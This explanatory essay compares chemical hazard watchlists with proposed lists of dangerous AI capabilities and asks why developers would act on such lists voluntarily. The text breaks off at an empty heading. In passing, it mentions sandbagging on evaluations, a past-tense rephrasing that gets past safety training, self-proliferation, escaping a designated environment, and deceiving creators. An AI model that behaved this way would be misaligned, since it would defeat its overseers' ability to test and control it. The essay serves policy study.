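# Published watchlists of hazardous AI capabilities and whether developers would act on them voluntarily

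## What is a watchlist, and what would substitution mean for an AI model?

ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit, maintains the SIN List (short for "Substitute It Now"), a public list of hazardous industrial chemicals. The list has no legal force. ChemSec publishes it so that companies can look for replacements before the law requires them to. The first edition, of 17 September 2008, had 267 chemicals (Crowell & Moring, *S.I.N. List Proposal For The Replacement of 267 Chemicals in The EU*, 2008). By October 2025, the list had more than 1,400 (ChemSec, 2025).

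A comparable list for AI would name things a model can do, such as finding software flaws an attacker could exploit, and would let each developer decide how to respond. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether developers would respond at all, because there is so little experience to draw on, but chemical policy has decades of it.

A watchlist is a public list of items that its publisher judges hazardous, with no legal duty to stop using them. A listing can still have some legal consequences, and European chemicals law has several levels between advice and a ban.

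Watchlists that only advise are the weakest kind. Process Engineering reported in *REACH* (2008) that the European industry association Cefic called the SIN List "obviously bare of any legal value" when it appeared. REACH is the European Union's main chemicals regulation.

A list that carries a duty to disclose is stronger. The Candidate List of substances of very high concern had 253 entries in February 2026, according to a notice from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that Debrecen Sun printed as *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026). Companies may still use these substances. But if an article contains more than 0.1 per cent of one by weight, the supplier must tell customers how to use the article safely, and the producer or importer must notify ECHA within six months of the listing.

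A permit requirement is stricter than disclosure. *SVHCs and Authorisation*, a guide from the Irish regulator HSA, describes the Authorisation List as a licensing system in which nobody may sell or use a listed substance after its "sunset date" unless the European Commission has authorised it. The strictest measure is a ban, which REACH calls a restriction. The Commission has adopted eleven restrictions since 2022, covering hundreds of substances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan*. ChemSec's *Pick Up the Pace* explains that the burden of proof also differs. Authorities must prove an unacceptable risk before they restrict a substance, whereas a company that wants an authorisation must justify its continued use.

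On this scale, the SIN List and the Candidate List are watchlists and the Authorisation List is not. The Candidate List is an awkward case because the Commission may later move its substances to the Authorisation List, so a company that drops one may be reacting to the disclosure duty, the prospect of needing a permit, or the hazard itself. An AI list from a non-profit would resemble the SIN List, while one from a government preparing a bill would be closer to the Candidate List.

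### Hazard and risk

Most disputes about such lists are about the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that could do harm, and risk is the likelihood that the harm will happen. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), uses the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk. Exposure connects the two. According to *Why a tiger is a hazard but not necessarily a risk*, from the German risk institute BfR, linseed and bitter apricot kernels release the poison hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but so little that people who follow the consumption instructions need not expect harm.

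ChemSec (2025) sums up the test for the SIN List as "Hazard only" in slides for a webinar. Under the test, which comes from REACH, a chemical qualifies if it can cause cancer, alter DNA or damage reproduction, if it persists in the environment and accumulates in the food chain, or if it gives cause for equivalent concern. ChemSec's *Updates* explains that the first edition also took some account of use. It included officially classified carcinogens and similar substances only where ChemSec expected some use other than as an intermediate, meaning a substance that a factory converts into another chemical. Cefic still objected that the list included benzene and styrene, which it described as "only used as intermediates". This objection concerns exposure and has no bearing on benzene's toxicity.

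ECHA's *Analysis of the SIN LIST* (2017) reviewed the list when it held nearly 900 substances, and shows how far the two ways of judging can diverge. More than 270 of the substances were regulated or in the process of being regulated, and authorities were examining about 280 more. But ECHA gave about 240 a low priority. Some 200 of those had no active registration, so little or none was on the European market. Authorities had assessed the other 40 or so and saw no need for further action, because exposure was low or the assessment had removed the toxicological concern. ECHA gives the example of quinoline, which is officially classified as a carcinogen. Companies use it only in industrial processes, at a limited number of sites, and it does not end up in finished articles.

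ChemSec replied that the analysis might give "a false impression" that the use of SIN List chemicals was under control, the Food Packaging Forum reported. The two positions are compatible, because ChemSec had asked which substances are dangerous in themselves, while ECHA had asked which ones to work on next. REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), covers both questions. Under Article 57, a substance's intrinsic properties determine whether it is eligible for the Authorisation List. Under Article 58, priority normally goes to substances that persist and accumulate, are in wide dispersive use or are handled in high volumes.

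The same disagreement is likely for AI. The hazard is what a model could do for a user who asked. Exposure depends on who can access the model, in what form, and with which safeguards. A developer might accept that its model can find exploitable flaws in software but still call the risk low because only vetted customers have access. A hazard-only watchlist would include the capability anyway. One argument for this is that exposure can change quickly. ECHA notes that a low-priority substance may become a priority as soon as its uses change, and a developer can change the exposure to a model in a day by publishing it.

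### Where a model's capabilities come from

A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An algorithm reduces the model's mistakes by adjusting its "weights", the strengths of the connections inside it. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications, then build it into a product, often with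 a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. At release, they either run the model as a service and keep the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an "open-weight" model.

A model's capabilities come from training. Developers don't write them in by hand at any of these stages, and may not predict them. They also can't read the capabilities off the finished weights, because what the model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of them and the techniques for interpreting them are still unreliable. A chemical manufacturer can state which solvent is in a drum, but an AI developer who knows what data went into training still has to test the model on tasks to learn what it can do.

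Those tests are much less dependable than a chemical assay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. It also reports that a user can sometimes get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. No set of tests covers every way people will use a general-purpose system. Failing to find a capability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, and a developer might declare in good faith that its model does not have a listed capability and be wrong.

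### What a list can name, and how a developer can respond

An entry on an AI watchlist might be a capability, a behaviour or a development practice. A capability is something a model can do if asked or directed, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A behaviour is something a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving its user. A development practice is something the developer does, and it can make a model less reliable even if it looks innocent. In a study that the report describes, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

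Of these, practices are the most like a chemical in a factory, because the developer chose them, knows about them and can stop them. Developers have to test a model to find its capabilities and behaviours, and do further work to change them. Security teams use a capability such as finding vulnerabilities, so they would need a substitute if it were removed. Hardly anyone wants a model that deceives them, so a developer that trains out this behaviour doesn't need to replace it with anything.

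Substitution means replacing a hazardous item with a less hazardous one that serves the same purpose. It is one of four responses open to a developer.

| Response | What the developer does | Hazard afterwards | Substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | Abandons the project, or leaves the relevant material out of the training data | Absent, if the attempt works | No |
| Remove it | Changes a trained model so that it loses the capability or behaviour | Absent or lower, if the attempt works | No |
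| Replace it | Offers a safer means to the same end | Lower | Yes |
| Keep it and restrict access | Filters requests and answers, or limits who may use the model | Unchanged, with less exposure | No |

Article 55 of the European Union's REACH regulation refers to "suitable alternative substances or technologies", so a process that needs no hazardous chemical would qualify as a replacement. Similarly, the replacement for an AI model need not be another general-purpose model. A company that wants its own code checked could use a narrow tool that scans for known types of flaw and cannot plan a network attack. Removing a capability, or never building it, is part of a substitution only if something else takes over the useful work. Otherwise, the developer has given the capability up, and its customers may go to a competitor that has not. Whether these approaches work technically is a separate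 question, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

Keeping a capability but restricting access to it is the AI counterpart of ECHA's decision on quinoline, because the hazard remains but few people come near it. This can reduce risk a great deal, and calling it evasion would be unfair, but it depends on containment. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. A watchlist could lead developers to add many filters and access rules without any of them giving up or replacing a listed capability, so anyone who judges the list by its results has to decide beforehand whether restricted access counts.

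### Earlier comparisons between AI and chemicals

Leigh Dodds (2020) had already compared AI with hazardous substances in a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* He called it a thought experiment, not a detailed or well-researched proposal. He started from the REACH principle of "no data no market", under which companies must register a substance and supply safety data before they may sell large amounts of it. The law also presses companies that register the same substance to share test results and costs, in part to spare laboratory animals. Dodds suggested requiring registration, agreed test protocols, documented evidence of safety and pooled data for well-defined AI applications such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. He conceded that the scheme suits systems with similar data requirements, of which there may be few, and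 that society may prefer to ban some applications outright.

A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with PFAS, a group of persistent synthetic compounds. DuPont's toxicologists began to notice the dangers of PFAS around 1961, and the company concealed them. The essay also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who likens AI to asbestos, a material that is useful, embedded everywhere and very hard to clean up. The essay is mainly about how American regulators learned to argue about such harms. A 1983 report for the National Research Council split risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, assessing exposure and characterising the overall risk. It separated all four from the decision about what to do.

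Neither Dodds nor the essay proposes a watchlist, but the 1983 scheme shows that a hazard-only watchlist leaves most of the work to companies. The watchlist's publisher identifies hazards, and the companies still estimate exposure and decide how much risk to accept.

The essay acknowledges that the analogy fails in some ways. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor change can alter how safe a model is. Limits on systems that produce text and images also affect free expression, unlike limits on a solvent. One could add that a chemical has a fixed identity. ChemSec records its entries by registry number, and in 2021 it removed a substance for the first time, after discovering that the EU's Official Journal had printed the wrong hazard category for it. Such a clear correction is hard to imagine for an entry like "finding software vulnerabilities",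 because models have that skill to different degrees and the publisher would first have to specify how much is too much.

Two further differences affect whether developers would act. First, a single model has many capabilities, and the harmful ones overlap with the ones that sell. Systems that write working code can also help write malware. A paint maker can remove a listed solvent from one product without changing its others, but a developer that reduces a model's knowledge of software flaws may also make it worse at programming. Second, the capability may be unintended. A manufacturer normally uses a chemical for a chosen purpose, so it knows what a replacement would have to do. An AI developer may discover a listed capability only after months of training, when it has already spent the money and has no recorded purpose for a substitute to serve.

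## Which public lists of hazardous AI capabilities already exist?

Researchers, governments and campaign groups have published lists of hazardous AI capabilities since 2023. Most fill a table or a few pages of a longer document, unlike the SIN List, a register where a company can look up the chemicals it uses. Depending on the list, developers are expected to test for a capability, have safeguards ready before a model acquires it, or never build or release it. Lists that call for a ban are addressed to governments. Until a government adopts the ban, these lists have no more legal force than the SIN List, and developers can only follow them voluntarily.

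### Capabilities to test for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) named nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell training, testing and real use apart. One capable of self-proliferation can break out of the computers it runs on, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere. The paper's first author worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, and its 21 authors included staff of two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

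Their criterion was the scale of possible harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political order. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although these could contribute to the same harms. They gave no score at which a model counts as having a capability. Instead, their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities together would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

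Shevlane and colleagues mainly want developers to test their models. If the results are worrying, a developer might delay or pause training, change its data or methods, or train a weaker model. They say developers should avoid training models that are both capable and misaligned enough to pose an extreme risk. But a developer could keep all nine capabilities in a model if it had strong controls against misuse and good evidence that the model behaves as intended.

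The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit. It lists three kinds of dangerous capability: offensive cyber capabilities, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The government also advised companies to test whether a model might copy itself to other computers and whether it causes social harms such as discrimination. Beyond testing, it suggested auditing training data and removing material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. It described the document as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it did not intend to make the contents mandatory.

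The government left companies to choose their own thresholds, but said a good one would rest on specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. Hardly any entry on the lists published since then would meet that standard.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers eight hazards: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliability, loss of control, effects on the labour market, and risks to human autonomy. It has the strongest official backing of these documents. The countries at the 2023 summit mandated the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, although the independent experts had full discretion over the content. It is hard to use as a watchlist because most of its headings are harms rather than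 capabilities. A developer can test whether a model can write malware, but not whether it will be free of "labour market impacts".

Two other lists are closer to what a testing team needs. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes three categories chosen for their relevance to national security: the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions. It calls for new benchmarks, partly because WMDP, a well-known benchmark, mostly measures what a model knows and not whether it can carry out a procedure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has four headings: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) matches these headings to tests. The code accompanies the EU's AI Act, so it is closer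 to the Candidate List than to a purely advisory list.

### Capabilities that trigger safeguards

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, took a different approach. A tripwire is a capability that obliges a developer to have particular protections in place, and to delay the model if it doesn't. Developers' own safety frameworks work in a similar way, but Karnofsky observed that the companies had never explained how they chose their tripwires. He proposed six, each an ability to do one of the following:

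- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a state weapons programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raise a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
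- automate AI research and development, or dramatically accelerate it.

Karnofsky gave more explicit criteria than anyone else. He wrote that a tripwire needs a plausible account of how the harm would occur, safeguards that are hard to put in place, a description precise enough to guide a test, and a chance of emerging relatively soon. It also needs very high potential damage, meaning a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

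These criteria measure risk, while the SIN List considers only hazard. Karnofsky counts the damage that would remain after society had responded. In his example, a model might be very good at fraud, but banks would probably improve their detection before the losses became large enough to qualify. On a hazard-only list, the same model would qualify as soon as it could commit the fraud. His method produces a shorter list that is easier to defend to a developer, but every entry depends on a forecast. He conceded that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of these threats.

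He also proposed what he called "limit evals", the hardest capability tests that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions. For the first tripwire, a model would guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume that it might have the dangerous capability.

### Capabilities to prohibit

Calls for "red lines" go further. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places them in the tradition of the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as so intolerable that only prohibition is acceptable. They therefore more closely resemble the ban on nerve gas than the SIN List.

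In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on five red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reported that, under these red lines, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its creators about its ability to do any of these things. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. A year later the World Economic Forum (2025) gave three similar examples, which it said were not exhaustive: unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction.

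*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated proposal that the campaign group ControlAI wrote after the 2024 Seoul summit, would bar developers from building four kinds of system: those that surpass humans at general tasks, those without a robust argument for their safety, those that can escape their designated environment, and those that improve other AI systems. A regulator would enforce the list and could revoke an offender's licence, delete its models and pursue it criminally.

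The proposal would require a licence for anyone training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold measures the computation used in training and doesn't directly measure what the model can do. The four prohibitions would also apply to models below the threshold.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has by far the most prominent support. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They want governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They signed only a demand that red lines should exist. The organisers offer ten examples but don't endorse any specific line, and they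 expect scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions.

Six of the ten examples concern how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance or launching nuclear weapons. The other four concern the systems themselves. Two would forbid developers from building a system that replicates or significantly improves itself without human authorisation, or one that nobody can shut down after losing control of it. The other two are narrower. The example on weapons of mass destruction prohibits only deployment, and the one on cyberattacks prohibits only "uncontrolled release", so a company could train a model with formidable hacking skills and keep it in-house.

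On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from frontier AI companies, tried to work out the details at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, groups their proposals into seven domains: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyber offence, control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. Some proposals would require developers to do without a capability. For example, publicly deployed systems "must not be able to generate" child sexual abuse material. However, the specific lines had "notable support" among the participants rather than full consensus, and the proposed thresholds for loss of control were "yet to be defined".

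Governments have mostly prohibited uses of AI rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. It finds that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on a use leaves the capability in the model, so it gives the developer no direct reason to look for a substitute for that capability.

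In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University recommended that the US and Chinese governments limit AI in nuclear command and military cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes four commitments, none of which names a capability.

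### Cyber offence from one list to the next

Suppose a model can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in widely used software, and its developer gives access only to vetted security firms. Whether the model has a listed capability depends on which list you use.

| List | What the cyber entry covers | Does this model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, evading detection inside a network, planting subtle bugs | Yes, at least in part |
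| UK government | Offensive capabilities, such as producing code that exploits flaws | Probably, if it also writes the exploits |
| IDAIS | Autonomous attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Not for finding flaws alone |
| Karnofsky | Raising a state's operations to the top tier, or dramatically faster discovery of valuable flaws | Only if the acceleration is dramatic |
| ControlAI | No cyber-offence entry; bars escape from a system's designated environment | Not for finding flaws alone |
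| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Not while access stays restricted |
| The Future Society | Large-scale attacks, autonomous zero-day discovery, exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Yes, if it works autonomously |
| *The LLM Mirage* | Agents that find vulnerabilities in large codebases or generate working exploits | Yes |

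Some of this variation reflects disagreement about the danger. Karnofsky doubted that finding and exploiting flaws was a major risk in itself, because software companies might use the same skill to fix their products first. He worried about a flood of flaws that defenders could not keep up with. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which relied largely on two exploits, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, and more such exploits could push annual losses into the tens of billions. Even so, he thought the case for his cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the same difficulty, since restrictions on harmful cyber uses can also slow down the people building defences.

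The Future Society lists autonomous zero-day discovery as an unacceptable risk, but the two red lines that experts in London discussed under that heading would not stop a developer from training a model to find software flaws. One would ban models that can hide messages in their output, and the other would limit models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure.

The thresholds are vaguer still. With terms like "serious" losses and "dramatically" faster discovery, a developer could easily conclude that its model falls short. Karnofsky offered example figures for some of his tripwires, but meant them for others to adjust. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes the discovery and exploitation of zero-days that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". That is measurable in principle, but it depends on the defenders as well as the model, so an unchanged model could cross the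 line if software companies became slower at issuing patches.

Existing tests don't settle whether a model has a hazardous capability. CySecBench, one of the tests in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, rates answers to requests for offensive help on a scale from flat refusal to complete working code. A model that always refuses would score well even if it had the skill. Karnofsky proposes a more demanding and more expensive test, which would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and check whether they find flaws significantly faster.

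Precision may also have a drawback. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that the AI researchers interviewed were divided over red lines, and that even supporters saw problems in applying them. One argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it gets from the abstract danger that prompted it. This objection is strongest for self-improvement, which is gradual and has already begun. It is weaker for cyber offence, where a tester can at least count flaws and check whether an exploit works.

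### How the lists compare with the SIN List

Alongside the SIN List, ChemSec publishes the names of companies that produce the listed chemicals and runs an online marketplace where suppliers advertise safer alternatives. Purchasing managers can use both, and the AI lists have no equivalent of either.

| List | Criterion for an entry | Names producers? | Updating | Safer alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
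| SIN List | Intrinsic hazard, using the REACH criteria | Yes, in a companion list | Repeated, since 2008 | Yes, through a separate marketplace |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Could contribute to extreme harm | No | Single paper | No |
| UK government | Could cause substantial harm through misuse or accident | No | Snapshot from 2023, intended for regular updating | No |
| Karnofsky | Five criteria, including damage above $10 billion or $100 billion | No | Single paper, offered as a sketch | No |
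| ControlAI | Threat to national or global security | No | Proposes a board to set thresholds | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Universally unacceptable risk | No | Web page revised since launch | No |
| The Future Society | Risk that participants thought nobody should permit | No | Record of one meeting | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Emerging risk, judged on scientific evidence | Arranged by hazard, not by company | New editions in 2025 and 2026 | No |

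"No" in the third column means that the list does not identify whose models have the capability. Several of the documents mention companies. For example, Karnofsky quotes the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the organisers of the Global Call cite the same three companies' frameworks as precedents. But a customer who wanted to avoid models with a listed capability could not identify them from any of these lists.

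The AI lists recommend safeguards, tighter security, weaker models or a halt, but none offers a safer way to do the same work. For example, none suggests a narrow scanning tool as a substitute for a model capable of cyber offence. The London proposals on power grids, water systems and finance come closest. They would let an AI system recommend an action but require a person to approve it, which keeps much of the benefit and removes the autonomous control.

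Shevlane and colleagues, the UK government and *The LLM Mirage* mainly ask for testing. Karnofsky also asks for safeguards and, if necessary, delay. The International AI Safety Report provides evidence about hazards but does not list capabilities for developers to give up. Only the red-line proposals ask anyone to give up a capability, and several of their entries restrict release or use instead.

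These groups most consistently want to prohibit self-improvement, and developers are most likely to resist that prohibition. Karnofsky expected developers to actively pursue automating AI research because it would speed up their own work. ControlAI would prohibit self-improvement entirely, while the IDAIS scientists and the organisers of the Global Call would allow it with human approval, which a developer could grant itself.

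## Why would a developer act on a list that does not bind it?

A developer that drops a listed capability has to pay for the work and may lose customers, so it will do so voluntarily only if it expects to lose more by keeping the capability. Economists have studied the same choice for companies that pollute. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, sort the theories into those in which a firm wants to attract customers, staff or investors and those in which it wants to head off or soften a future law.

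### The threat of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) provides the basic model of the legal motive. Suppose a legislature will pass a law with probability p unless a firm agrees to act voluntarily, and complying with the law would cost the firm C. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × C, so the firm will accept voluntary measures that cost up to that amount. For example, a firm facing a one-in-five chance of a law that would cost it $50 million will spend up to $10 million on voluntary measures to avoid the law.

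Fleckinger and Glachant give a more general version for a firm that has already done something about its pollution. The firm's limit is p times the cost of the legal standard, plus (1 − p) times the cost of what it already does. For a firm that has done nothing, the second part is zero and the limit is p × C. They also explain that a regulator would settle for less than the law would require because the agreement is certain, whereas a bill may fail, and because the regulator saves the effort of steering a bill through the legislature. Segerson and Miceli found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier version of their paper, that a more probable law generally leads to larger voluntary cuts. A high enough probability can produce the best level of cuts for society, but doesn't guarantee it.

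The model fits pollution better than it fits AI capabilities. A factory facing a weak threat can cut its emissions slightly, but a developer may have to choose between keeping a capability and removing it. If removal costs the same with or without a law, p × C is always less than the cost of removal, so the threat alone never justifies it. The developer would then look for a cheaper measure, such as restricting access. Removal can still be worthwhile if the law would add costs that a developer avoids by acting voluntarily, such as licences, audits and a fixed deadline.

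A list makes a difference if it raises p, the probability of regulation, for instance because legislators use it as a draft. That is plausible for the European Union's Candidate List, whose entries can move to the Authorisation List, and less so for a list from a non-profit. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when the threat of regulation is strong. For example, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) reports that German energy companies made voluntary agreements when the government threatened a carbon tax, and that Norwegian companies did so under the threat of a tax on packaging.

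But governments often turn to voluntary schemes because they can't pass a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes such schemes as possibly "weak tools" used when political opposition rules out a tax. *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) found that more than a third of American voluntary initiatives dealt with global warming, where the political will for strict standards was lacking. It adds that American agencies cannot credibly threaten new regulation, because Congress limits their role in lawmaking. An advisory list may therefore suggest that p is low. p may also be low for many entries on an AI watchlist, since governments have mostly prohibited uses of AI rather than capabilities.

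### Acting early to prevent a law

In the basic model, the firm takes p as given. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) lets the firm influence p. People who want a law have to organise and campaign, which is expensive. If the firm improves beforehand, they may have too little left to gain from a law to justify the expense.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of campaigners and winning it would cost them 30. They would gain 20, so they campaign. If the firm first makes voluntary improvements worth 25 to them, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. They end up with a gain of 25 instead of 20. In this case, forestalling the law helps both the campaigners and the firm. It can still hurt other people who would have benefited from the law, because the firm only has to satisfy those who would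 otherwise campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. The measure is indirect, and where more people join conservation groups, firms may also have greener customers and more critical neighbours. Some of the effect may be due to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

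Fleckinger and Glachant show how forestalling a law can harm the public. In their model, a regulator pushes less hard for a law if the firm has already made some improvement, because there is less to gain, and this lowers p. If the regulator can only legislate, the public still benefits, since it has the firm's early improvement even if the bill fails. But if the regulator would rather negotiate an agreement, the public loses, because the firm first makes a modest improvement to weaken the threat of a law and then gets easier terms.

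This result depends on the model's assumptions. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, the firm's early action leaves the public neither better nor worse off. Lyon and Maxwell reached the opposite conclusion in 2003 with a model in which the regulator tries to legislate first and subsidises voluntary action only if that fails. Still, the harmful case is easy to imagine for AI. A developer could remove the item on a watchlist that is cheapest to remove, publicise the removal, and so weaken the case for a law covering the items it wants to keep.

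### Buyers, investors, staff and courts

Some firms act because their customers care. Brouhle and colleagues explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicises the participants in some of its programmes so that buyers and investors can favour cleaner firms. They call it an open question whether this works. Buyers have more reason to believe a neutral third party than a firm advertising its own record. A watchlist could give buyers a neutral standard, but only if they can find out which models have the listed capabilities, and the existing AI lists don't name those models.

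Investors may reward restraint for ethical reasons. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), mention socially responsible fund managers who favour firms that adopt their trade association's standards. Other investors worry about future laws and lawsuits, and a watchlist informs them about a cost that p × C already includes. Fleckinger and Glachant also cite theories in which a firm makes commitments to motivate its workers and managers. This could matter a lot to a developer whose best researchers could easily find work elsewhere.

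Avoiding future liability is another motive for voluntary action, which Innes and Sam (2008) list alongside deterring boycotts and raising rivals' costs. Once a respected body has published a hazard, a developer that is sued will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But King and Lenox point out that a firm can also cite an industry scheme in court to argue that it followed commonly accepted practice. This defence becomes stronger if every developer keeps a listed capability behind similar safeguards.

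Finally, a list can help firms that would act only if their competitors did the same. It identifies the item for all of them to drop, so they don't have to negotiate over it. But they need to agree on what the entry means, which is hard with thresholds as vague as those on the existing AI lists. They also need some assurance that the others will comply. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement.

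### A worked example

A developer can add these motives together and weigh them against the cost of acting. In an example with invented figures, removing a capability would cost a developer 20. There is a 30 per cent chance of a law that would cost it 100, including audits and licences, and removing the capability now would avoid this expected cost of 30. It would also earn goodwill from buyers worth 15. Keeping the capability would therefore cost the developer an expected 45, compared with 20 for removing it.

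The cost of dropping the capability also depends on lost sales, which vary with what rivals do. If rivals keep it, customers who want it will leave, and the developer loses sales worth 60. The loss is only 10 if rivals drop it too, because those customers have nowhere better to go.

| Situation | Cost of keeping | Cost of dropping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep the capability | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 60 = 80 | Keep |
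| Rivals drop it | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Drop |
| Rivals drop it, but forgone sales are still 60 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 20 + 60 = 80 | Keep |
| Rivals drop it, and the threat of a law disappears | 0 + 15 = 15 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Keep |

If dropping the capability loses the developer 60 in sales when its rivals keep it but only 10 when they drop it too, the developer does whatever its rivals do. If all developers have the same costs, they may all keep the capability at a cost of 45 each, even though dropping it together would cost each of them only 30. A watchlist that got them to do so would help, without any change in the law.

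If forgone sales are 60 whether or not rivals drop the capability, dropping it costs the developer more than keeping it. This could happen because customers buy the model for that capability and would stop paying without it, whatever other developers offered, or because the last developer to keep it would win the customers its rivals had turned away. Coordination then makes no difference, and the developer needs a stronger reason to drop the capability. With the other figures unchanged, dropping it is cheaper only if the probability of a law exceeds 65 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when rivals drop it and forgone sales are only 10.

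A good substitute would also change the result. If the developer could offer a safer tool that kept 40 of the 60 in sales at no extra cost, dropping the capability would cost 40 and would be worthwhile even if rivals kept theirs.

### Free riding

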